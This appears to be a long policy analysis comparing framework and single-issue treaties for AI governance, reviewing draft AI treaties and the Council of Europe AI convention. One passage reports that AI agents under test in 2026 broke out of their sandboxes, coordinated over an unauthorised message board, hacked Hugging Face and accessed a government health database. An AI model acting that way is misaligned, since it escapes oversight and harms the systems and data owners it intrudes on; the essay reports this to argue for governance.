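A single-issue treaty can avoid much of the problem if its drafters put the details in an annex that is easy to change. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals subject to the strictest controls this way. In 2019, after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent, its parties added agents of that type to the list, and the change took effect about six months later without new ratifications. They could do this because the treaty already banned all chemical weapons in general terms, so the list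 only determined what states had to declare and open to inspection.

Frameworks can be rigid too, because they fix the procedure even though they leave the substance open. Koremenos and colleagues point out that international institutions adapt slowly to changes in power. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of decisions made in 1944 and 1945. The CCW's consensus practice has similarly lasted because a government that benefits from its veto has no reason to give it up.

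Drafters who are unsure what the rules should be may therefore achieve more by designing a good voting procedure than by keeping the duties vague.

### Verification

Some single-issue treaties provide for inspections in their original text. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed, check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states must then conclude its own agreement with the agency. Like a framework convention, the NPT therefore relied on a second step, but it named the inspector, made the step compulsory and set a deadline, which many states missed.

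The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, with a long annex on verification and its own inspectorate. Members must declare their weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors visit them. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

The verification systems work less well for what states conceal. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the NPT, and Syria did not declare all its chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Any party to that convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Negotiators also needed more than a decade to agree on the convention's detailed text, which then took another four years to enter into force.

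The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving verification until later. It banned the weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. The parties began negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Because the ban was already in force, the United States could keep it without accepting inspectors. This is only one case, but it suggests that states should bargain over inspections while they still have something else to offer each other.

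Drafters can also choose rules that are easy to check. Downs and colleagues discuss efforts to stop tankers from dumping oily water at sea. Limits on discharges were hard to police because few people could see what a ship did in mid-ocean. Requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks worked much better, since officials could inspect ships in port and detain those without them. Both models can use such rules, but a framework that only requires "appropriate measures" gives an inspector nothing definite to check.

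### A calculation over ten years

Some of these trade-offs are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a treaty's value is its coverage multiplied by its depth and by the number of years it is in force. Coverage is the share of the harmful activity under the treaty, and a depth of 1 means the treaty would completely solve the problem wherever it applies. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

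In a ten-year example, a single-issue treaty and a framework convention both enter into force at the end of year 2 and stay in force for the remaining eight years. The treaty covers 40% of the activity at a depth of 0.6, so its value is 0.4 × 0.6 × 8, or 1.92. The framework convention covers 90% at a depth of only 0.1, so its value is 0.9 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.72. The framework convention is 1.20 behind, and only a protocol can close the gap.

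Suppose the protocol would raise 70% of the activity from a depth of 0.1 to 0.6. That adds 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, for each year it is in force. The two models have equal expected value when the probability of success equals the gap of 1.20 divided by the total the protocol would add.

| Extra years until the protocol is in force | Years left | Value added | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.10 | 57% |
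| 3 | 5 | 1.75 | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.05 | Cannot catch up |

Earlier protocols took a median of about four years just to get from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, negotiators would need to have the protocol ready for adoption on the day the framework took effect, and the protocol would still need an 86% chance of success.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. If the framework's own duties had a depth of 0.2, a protocol four years later would need a probability of only 43%. If the single-issue treaty took two years longer to enter into force, which is plausible for a treaty with detailed inspections, the figure would be 51%. Over twenty years instead of ten, it would be 55%. So the framework looks worst when its general duties are very weak and the problem is urgent.

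The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse the answer:

- Some problems depend on the worst-behaved state. Air pollution adds up, so covering 40% of it does some good. But if a single non-member could release a dangerous virus that spreads everywhere, rules for 40% or even 70% of the world's laboratories might be worth very little.
- The activity may move to countries outside the treaty, which would reduce the value of the narrow treaty most. Trade restrictions against non-members could have the opposite effect and draw more states in.
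- It considers only one problem, while a framework might also lead to protocols on others.
- It assumes that the single-issue treaty will succeed. A fair comparison would reduce its value by the chance that the negotiations fail.

### A test from business and human rights

In the UN talks on business and human rights, governments and scholars have discussed both models as ways to hold companies responsible for abuses, especially when they operate across borders. The UN has had non-binding principles on the subject since 2011. In 2014 its Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a treaty, which many Western industrialised states opposed.

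The United States first joined the talks in October 2021. It rejected the draft under discussion but said it was open to alternatives, including "a legally binding framework agreement" that would build on the 2011 principles, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Framing Business & Human Rights?* (2022). That article introduces a debate among legal scholars about the idea. Giulia Botta's contribution on the same blog, *Unpacking the Potentials of a Framework Agreement on Business and Human Rights*, starts from the deadlock over the detailed treaty, which fits Matz-Lück's view of when states turn to frameworks.

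Supporters of a framework mostly argued from uncertainty. Claire Methven O'Brien, who had published a draft framework text in 2020, pointed out that national rules on companies' human rights duties were still changing quickly, so a prescriptive treaty could soon be obsolete. Lucas Roorda thought the draft's detailed rules on which courts could hear a case might create more problems than they solved. Roorda wanted a framework that explicitly committed to protocols on particular obstacles victims face, which is stronger than a general power to adopt protocols. Nils Grohmann proposed monitoring rules for the parent convention itself.

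Opponents of a framework feared losing the treaty's substance. Larry Catá Backer favours a framework in *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). But he quotes an earlier warning by Doug Cassel and Anita Ramasastry that a framework would probably not provide, at first, what the treaty's supporters mainly want: enforceable corporate accountability and effective remedies for victims. Flávia do Amaral Vieira argued that changing course would waste years of work by civil society groups.

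Tara Van Ho made the most damaging objection. She argued that the United States would not ratify any treaty on the subject because of its domestic politics and legal system, so there was little point in weakening the text to bring it back into the negotiations. A framework gives up depth to gain participation, so it gains nothing if the additional states never join. If the framework and its protocol covered only the same 40% of activity as the single-issue treaty in the ten-year calculation, the framework would match the treaty only if the protocol entered into force on the same day as the framework. Any delay would leave the framework behind the treaty.

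But Van Ho's argument is about one country. Other governments that disliked the draft might have joined a framework, and their companies matter too. The working group was also still negotiating the detailed treaty in 2025, eleven years after receiving its mandate, so the calculation's assumption that a single-issue treaty could be in force within two years would have been far too optimistic here.

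## Which AI treaties have been proposed, broad and narrow?

Most proposed AI treaties have not got as far as the business and human rights talks, which have a UN mandate to draft a text. But the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. Researchers and campaigners wrote most of the other proposals, some as full legal drafts and some as lists of provisions. Singapore raised the idea of a framework convention at the UN in September 2026, but it does not appear to have published a text.

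### A framework convention with nine possible protocols

One of the broadest proposals comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) start from three problems they think no government can solve alone: sharing the benefits of AI, preventing global catastrophes, and making legitimate decisions about how far to develop the technology. A handful of companies now make those decisions for everyone.

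The parent convention would contain little detail. Its objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. Under its principles, states should do enough together to be effective, limit national sovereignty as little as possible, and prepare for the worst case. It would create a COP and leave most other bodies to the protocols, so that states can agree on the convention quickly.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give nine examples of subjects that protocols could cover. Three concern benefits: access to AI tools, public goods such as vaccines, and a fair share of the economic gains. Four concern risks: catastrophes, concentrated power, AI persuasive enough to threaten freedom of thought, and military use. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including systems that might be sentient.

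The first protocol would cover global public safety. Its parties could not allow anyone under their control to develop or use AI that poses an unacceptable risk to the world. They would also have to enforce common standards and cooperate with inspections. The rules would get stricter as the risk rises.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
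| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve |

Suppose a company plans a new model. A scientific commission would estimate the risk from models of that type, based on capability tests and rough indicators such as computing power. A council of states would already have decided how much risk each level allows. If the model fell in the second level, a national regulator could license it under standards set by an international agency. A separate body would settle disputes.

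The proposal's weak point is its reliance on risk estimates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare their thresholds with those in the nuclear industry, where the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically be below one in 10,000. Engineers have decades of data on reactors, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. When scientists disagree, the proposal would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. That is sensible for safety, but it would also increase competition for seats on the commission.

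The proposal has no voting rule for the council, even though the council would set the thresholds and decide on amendments. This is a serious gap because voting rules mattered a great deal in the ozone treaties and the CCW.

### An instrument with annexes, and Singapore's suggestion

In January 2026, two researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposed a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a single framework instrument with six annexes:

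- a common framework for testing the most advanced models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules more compatible
- a paper on options for future institutions.

I doubt this would be a framework convention in the legal sense, because declarations and guidelines are usually not binding and an options paper creates no duties. The annexes also differ from treaty annexes such as the Montreal Protocol's list of products. Each covers a separate subject, so they are more like protocols, except that states don't have to ratify them.

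Camelli and de Mooij designed the roadmap for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting that the General Assembly created in 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It could help prepare for a treaty, but it is not a negotiating forum, so governments would need a separate mandate to draft one.

The roadmap does give poorer states a reason to take part. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries are outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance and that more than 150 have no major AI computing hub. A treaty that only restricts advanced models protects those governments from other countries' mistakes but doesn't help them use AI themselves.

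Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was more explicit about a treaty in his General Assembly address on 26 September 2026. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that he told states to consider every possibility, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested a body to set common technical standards, citing the UN's telecommunications and nuclear energy agencies as examples.

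Balakrishnan ruled out calling for a halt to AI development because he thought it was too late, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He left almost everything else open, including the convention's duties, the subjects of any protocols, and who would negotiate them and by when. He also asked states only to explore the idea, which is much weaker than proposing a text.

At an event in New York around the same time, Balakrishnan asked whether the world needs a UN convention on AI and cited the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). Those treaties are so different that it was unclear which model he had in mind. The law of the sea convention has 320 articles, and states spent nine years negotiating it and another 12 bringing it into force. Governments negotiated the much shorter climate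 convention in under two years and left the emission limits for later.

### The compute cap of 2023

The narrow proposals mostly regulate computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the compute used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and governments can track the specialised chips used for training. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

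*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty, written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture. It bans the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must adopt safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains), regardless of how little compute they need.

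GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, already exceeded the cap, as later estimates put its training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the draft bans possession and use as well as development, its parties would have had to withdraw GPT-4 when many people were using it.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it. This would avoid a long wait like the Kyoto Protocol's, but two countries with no AI companies could bring the treaty into force without affecting any AI models.

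The draft also leaves important matters for later. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but the text has no voting rule or amendment procedure, so under the general law of treaties, changing the cap would need every party's consent. A future international agency could adjust it more easily, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one and about letting independent evaluators investigate within their borders. Until then, each government reports its own large concentrations of chips.

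Miotti's draft is narrow in scope, but it resembles a hybrid convention because its prohibition would bind from the start, while its inspectorate would depend on a second agreement that might never be reached. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks an inspectorate, and its parties have not agreed to create one in more than 50 years.

Other proposals use very different numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found regulatory thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in four proposals for international agreements, a ten-thousandfold range. The proposals differ in how cautious they are, and scientists cannot yet identify a safe level. The same review describes a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that certifies states. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, much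 as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties.

### A treaty that pauses AI only on evidence of danger

Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Barten and Scholefield work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks of human extinction. The treaty has a compute threshold too, but crossing it leads to audits rather than an automatic ban. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would examine a model at intervals during its development. They would need access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

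The treaty would also require accredited private auditors to check each developer's security and risk management. Cloud computing firms would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. States would track sales of AI hardware, look for undeclared data centres and allow inspections. Ideally, the rules would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be ineffective without the United States and China. Unlike Cass-Beggs and colleagues, they would not exempt an international laboratory.

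The institutes, not the treaty text, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. This would give them more freedom than the parties to the Montreal Protocol have, since that treaty began with agreed numbers.

Governments should find a conditional pause easier to accept than a ban, because they give up nothing until there is evidence of danger. But that evidence may be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's institute, which has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute could therefore stop almost all development if it must be convinced of safety before work continues, or miss many dangers if it must find them before work stops.

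Their recommendations also include no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. If the American institute cleared an American model and its Chinese counterpart objected, the treaty would need some way to decide between them.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while leaving current AI in use.

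The draft prohibits new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. The cap is again below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, used roughly four and five times the permitted compute.

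States would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. This limit would help enforce the ban at 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 perform 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, an undeclared group would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban.

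A violator could shorten those four years by linking many small groups of chips over the internet or by finding more efficient training methods, so the draft restricts research on both. This is probably its most intrusive part, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research. MIRI proposes an enforcement agency in each country and protection for whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues also mention interviews with researchers.

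An executive council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. At first only the United States and China would be members. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. They therefore want the two governments to start the agreement and nearly all other states to join later, under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

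Enforcement could extend to military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI cites the powers of the UN Security Council as a precedent, but using those powers requires a decision by the Council. The UN Charter otherwise allows force only in self-defence, and a new treaty cannot remove that protection from states that never joined. The military clause would therefore have a weak legal basis against a country outside the agreement, where it might matter most.

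Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and hurting the industry. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiating limits. Even this narrow treaty would follow a series of weaker commitments, though without a parent convention to connect them.

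### Red lines and definitions

A third group of proposals sets red lines, which are things AI must never do or be used for. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful human uses of AI from red lines on the behaviour of AI systems. Its examples include unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for wider prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Such red lines could go into one short treaty or several protocols.

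Red lines describe the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but they are harder to enforce in advance. A government can measure compute before and during training but may discover a forbidden behaviour only after the model exists. A treaty could use compute to decide which models inspectors must test for forbidden behaviours.

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. But existing texts define superintelligence differently. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier MIRI draft, whose *Article II* covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, has a much lower threshold. It includes systems that match human performance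 across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say current models already do. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The MIRI draft on the book's website treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended.

### Who can change the rules?

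Because AI is developing quickly, proposals for narrow treaties have come to include tools from framework conventions. In the draft on the book's website, *Article III* creates a Conference of the Parties (COP) that adopts and revises annexes on the recommendation of an executive council. According to the draft's introduction, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, different treaties are expected to cover different parts of the text.

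The later MIRI draft concentrates this power. A technical body can update most definitions, including the compute thresholds, unless a member of the executive council vetoes the change. In an emergency, the body's director, acting alone, can change key thresholds for up to 30 days. Fundamental changes need an amendment, which only the council has to approve.

These updates need no ratification, so they are much faster than new protocols and more like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. Developing countries as a group can block a Montreal adjustment, but under MIRI's draft, Brazil or India could join and then be bound by limits that only the United States and China could veto. Those states might reasonably ask for a council seat before joining, and Scher and colleagues allow for the council to expand.

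The broad and narrow proposals therefore overlap. The safety protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues is about as demanding as the narrow treaties, but states would agree to it in a second step. The table compares the main proposals and omits the red lines because they have no treaty text.

| Proposal | Scope | Who must join | What binds on the first day | What is left for later | How compliance is checked |
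|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, parent convention | Benefits, risks and decisions about AI | Aims for all states | Shared objectives and principles | Up to nine protocols and most institutions | Review mechanism, not specified |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, safety protocol | Catastrophic risks | A core group, then all states | Ban on unacceptable risks, common standards | Risk thresholds and detailed standards | International agency |
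| Camelli and de Mooij | Risks, benefits and compatible rules | Open to all UN members | Unclear, as several annexes would be non-binding | Choice of institutions | Shared model tests and disclosure |
| Singapore's suggestion | AI safeguards | Not specified | Not specified | Almost everything | Possibly a new international body |
| Miotti, 2023 draft | Advanced AI | Any two states | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, safeguards from 10²¹ | Agency and independent investigations | Governments report their own chips |
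| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold | The United States and China | Audits, reporting and a duty to pause dangerous models | Level of the threshold | Safety institutes, hardware tracking and inspections |
| Scher and colleagues | Development towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly all states | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²², controls on chips and research | Updated thresholds and research restrictions | Chip tracking, on-site inspectors and national intelligence |

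## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention show?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only broad AI treaty that governments have negotiated and signed. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, though it has not entered into force because too few signatories have ratified it. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union (EU) and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. It adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September that year.

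### What the treaty requires

The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, but it has no compute threshold and no special rules for the most capable models. Its seven principles are human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters deliberately kept these very general, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is a good guide to what the drafters meant.

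The duties on remedies are more specific. Suppose a city uses an AI system to help it decide housing benefit claims and rejects one. The state must ensure that the city has documented the system, and that the claimant can get enough information to challenge the decision and can complain to an authority. Where appropriate, the state must also ensure that people are told they are dealing with a machine and not a person. The remedies apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and the right to challenge a decision applies only where the system "substantially informed" it. Each state decides how to interpret these two conditions.

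Article 16 requires parties to have the risks of AI systems assessed and reduced before use and, where appropriate, repeatedly during use. The assessments must consider how severe and likely the harm is and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected. A government can sort systems into risk categories by law, leave the assessments to the agencies and companies concerned, or do both.

Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it regards as incompatible with human rights. Campaigners had wanted the treaty to prohibit some uses, but it contains no common list of banned uses. Two parties might both be complying even if one bans live face recognition in public places and the other allows it.

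Independent national bodies must oversee all this. Each party reports to the COP within two years of joining and periodically after that. The COP can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. It meets only when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. That committee represents the governments of the 46 member states and takes the Council of Europe's main decisions.

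### How the treaty covers private companies

Whether the treaty should cover private companies was one of the most contentious questions in the talks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the dispute partly from interviews with participants. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, and wanted other companies covered only if a state opted in. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which largely prevailed.

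Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". A firm that scores benefit claims for a city is therefore covered in every country that has joined the convention, but if it scores loan applications for a bank, its obligations depend on the country.

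The convention binds governments to address the risks of private activity, so Hoxtell goes a little too far in describing most of that activity as exempt. But the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as a way of meeting this duty, which would make a breach very hard for other governments to prove.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations on this point. The EU and Norway will apply the convention's duties to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, a detailed law it passed in 2024. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead.

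### National security, defence and research

American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, but they eventually gave way to EU opposition. EU governments had insisted on keeping military, defence and national security uses out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. According to Hoxtell, the Americans reasoned that if the convention covered national security, countries such as China would have to accept limits on their security services before they could join.

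Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Other international law still applies to those activities. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers the civilian uses of systems built for both civilian and security purposes. Civil society groups warned that governments could use the exemption as a blanket excuse for abuses.

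The convention excludes national defence altogether, because the Council of Europe's statute puts it outside the organisation's remit. It also excludes research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless testing the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does little to regulate the training of increasingly powerful models, which most of the single-issue AI proposals are meant to control.

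### Who negotiated, who signed and who ratified

Far more states negotiated the convention than have signed it. The table uses the Dutch database's record of 23 October 2026.

| Group | Took part in the talks | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other states | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| The EU itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
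| Total | 58 | 21 | 1 |

The five signatories from outside Europe are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part in the talks but have not signed. China, India and Russia did not take part. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June 2026.

The EU signed for its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from countries that are. In practice,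 that means the 15 non-EU signatories, unless some EU countries sign for themselves.

This pace is slow but not unusual. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took 31 months from signature to entry into force. The AI convention would have to enter into force by April 2027 to match it.

The more serious problem is that the United States may not ratify the convention. Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump, who also rescinded the Biden order that had shaped the American position. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States in, so they may have given up depth without securing its membership. Tara Van Ho objected to a weaker treaty on business and human rights for the same reason. The EU lost little by the compromise, since the AI Act binds its companies anyway. The loss is greater in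 countries with no such law, where the convention could have been the main source of rules for companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom might also have stayed away from a stricter text, but none of them has ratified this one.

### Is it really a framework convention?

The convention has an objective, general duties and a Conference of the Parties (COP), so it contains most of what a framework convention needs, but it is much weaker on the second step, adopting protocols. Its preamble recognises that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues, and Article 23 lets the COP consider this. But it doesn't specify a subject, date or procedure for any protocol. Hoxtell writes that the COP could adopt protocols, whereas the explanatory report describes it only as proposing amendments and giving opinions on them.

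The Council of Europe has used "framework" in another sense before. Its framework convention on national minorities, in force since 1998, sets out principles for each state to carry out through its own laws and policies, and it has never had a protocol. The AI convention follows this pattern closely. Many of its articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply by keeping laws it already has. Administrative measures, court decisions and non-binding guidance can also count toward compliance.

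So far, the detail has come from national and EU law and from HUDERIA, a risk assessment method that the Council of Europe developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. HUDERIA helps officials and companies identify how a system could affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on it in June 2025. It should make national assessments more alike, but its use is voluntary.

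### How could the rules get stricter?

The ozone treaties gave their parties several quick ways to tighten the rules. The AI convention has almost none of them.

| Route | Under the AI convention |
|---|---|
| New protocol | Possible, but the text contains no procedure |
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers approves it, then every party must accept it |
| Annex with a right to opt out | None |
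| Adjustment by vote | None |
| COP decision | Non-binding recommendations |

Any party can veto an amendment, so each new party makes the convention harder to amend. The drafters wanted the convention to develop uniformly. They intended the amendment procedure mainly for minor technical changes and expected major changes to come through amending protocols. After joining, Canada or Japan could block an amendment, but neither has a vote in the Committee of Ministers, which decides whether the parties can consider it.

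New protocols are a more promising route. The cybercrime convention, which also requires every party to accept an amendment, has never been amended. But it has a similar clause about supplementing the treaty, and its members have used separate protocols to add rules on racist material online and on electronic evidence. A reluctant party can stay out of such a protocol but cannot stop the others from joining it. If the AI convention's members adopted protocols in the same way, it would become a full framework convention without any change to its text.

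### Does it add anything, and why would outsiders join?

Critics can cite the convention's explanatory report, which says that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The convention requires each party to apply to AI the human rights obligations it already has, so a state that has accepted few human rights treaties takes on less than one that has accepted many. EU countries can also keep applying EU law among themselves, so the convention will change very little between France and Germany, for example.

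But the same report refers to "specific new obligations" in the article on remedies. Many countries will have a new duty to document AI systems so that people can use their long-standing right to challenge official decisions. Judges, including those at the European Court of Human Rights, could also use the convention when they apply older rights to AI. The convention probably adds most in smaller countries that have no AI law, provided they can afford the oversight bodies it requires.

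Only the EU and the states that negotiated the convention may sign it. Other states cannot join until it enters into force, so their absence is not evidence that they are uninterested. According to Hoxtell, Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in becoming observers in the Council's AI work.

Joining the convention is harder than Hoxtell suggests in calling it universally open. The Committee of Ministers must invite each newcomer, and every existing party must agree, so a single party could keep China out, for example. These rules may suit governments that want a treaty among like-minded democracies, but they would be a poor basis for one that aims to include every major AI power.

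A state that joins gets a seat at the COP and some influence over how other members interpret the treaty. Early members will have the most influence because they must agree on the COP's rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members from outside the Council of Europe must report on their conduct and help pay for the meetings. The convention has no fund for poorer countries and gives members no trade advantages, and states can use HUDERIA for free without signing.

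Defenders of the AI convention point to the cybercrime treaty, which began as a European project and now has about 80 parties around the world. Hoxtell says that treaty has lasted because its broad principles did not depend on particular technologies. But the cybercrime treaty also defines specific crimes and obliges its members to help one another's investigators, so a government that joins can get evidence from abroad. The AI convention requires cooperation too, but mostly information sharing. Unless a protocol adds a benefit reserved for members, governments outside Europe can copy the convention's principles into their own laws without taking on its reporting duties.

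## Does AI suit a two-step treaty?

The Council of Europe's convention covers many uses of AI but does little about the training of advanced models. A global framework convention could cover both, though its duties would probably be weak in the early years. This approach suits AI in that AI keeps producing new kinds of problem and one model can serve many purposes. But serious harm may occur before countries agree on a protocol, and because so few countries build the most capable models, a narrow agreement among them might be enough. Supporters argue that a framework could bring together governments that disagree about AI. The events of 2026 only partly support that claim, mainly because of the position of the United States.

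### New kinds of problem, and a long wait for rules

Villalobos and Maas think the Collingridge dilemma applies well to AI. In this dilemma, regulators must choose between acting before they know enough and waiting until it is too late to change much. Nobody knows how capable AI systems will become or which responses to their risks will work, so Villalobos and Maas would leave many of the specific rules to protocols.

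Some of the expected changes in AI would only require updating a treaty's numerical limits. For example, better training methods could soon make any of the proposed limits on computing power too high. A treaty can allow for that with an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. Protocols are more useful when a problem appears that the first negotiators did not foresee.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent also accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. If a 2023 treaty had limited only the compute used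 to train each model, it would probably have had no rule for agents working together during a test. The Council of Europe's treaty, finished in 2024, excludes most systems still in development.

A framework handles the second half of the dilemma less well. While governments wait for a protocol, companies and public services build more of their work on AI, which makes strict rules more expensive. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that AI's risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or the harm harder to repair.

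The table shows how long the wait could be if talks on a framework convention opened in January 2027 and kept to the pace of earlier treaties.

| Step | Pace taken from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted | Climate convention: 18 months of talks | July 2028 |
| Convention in force | Climate convention: 22 months after adoption | May 2030 |
| First protocol adopted | Ozone treaties: 30 months after the convention's adoption | January 2031 |
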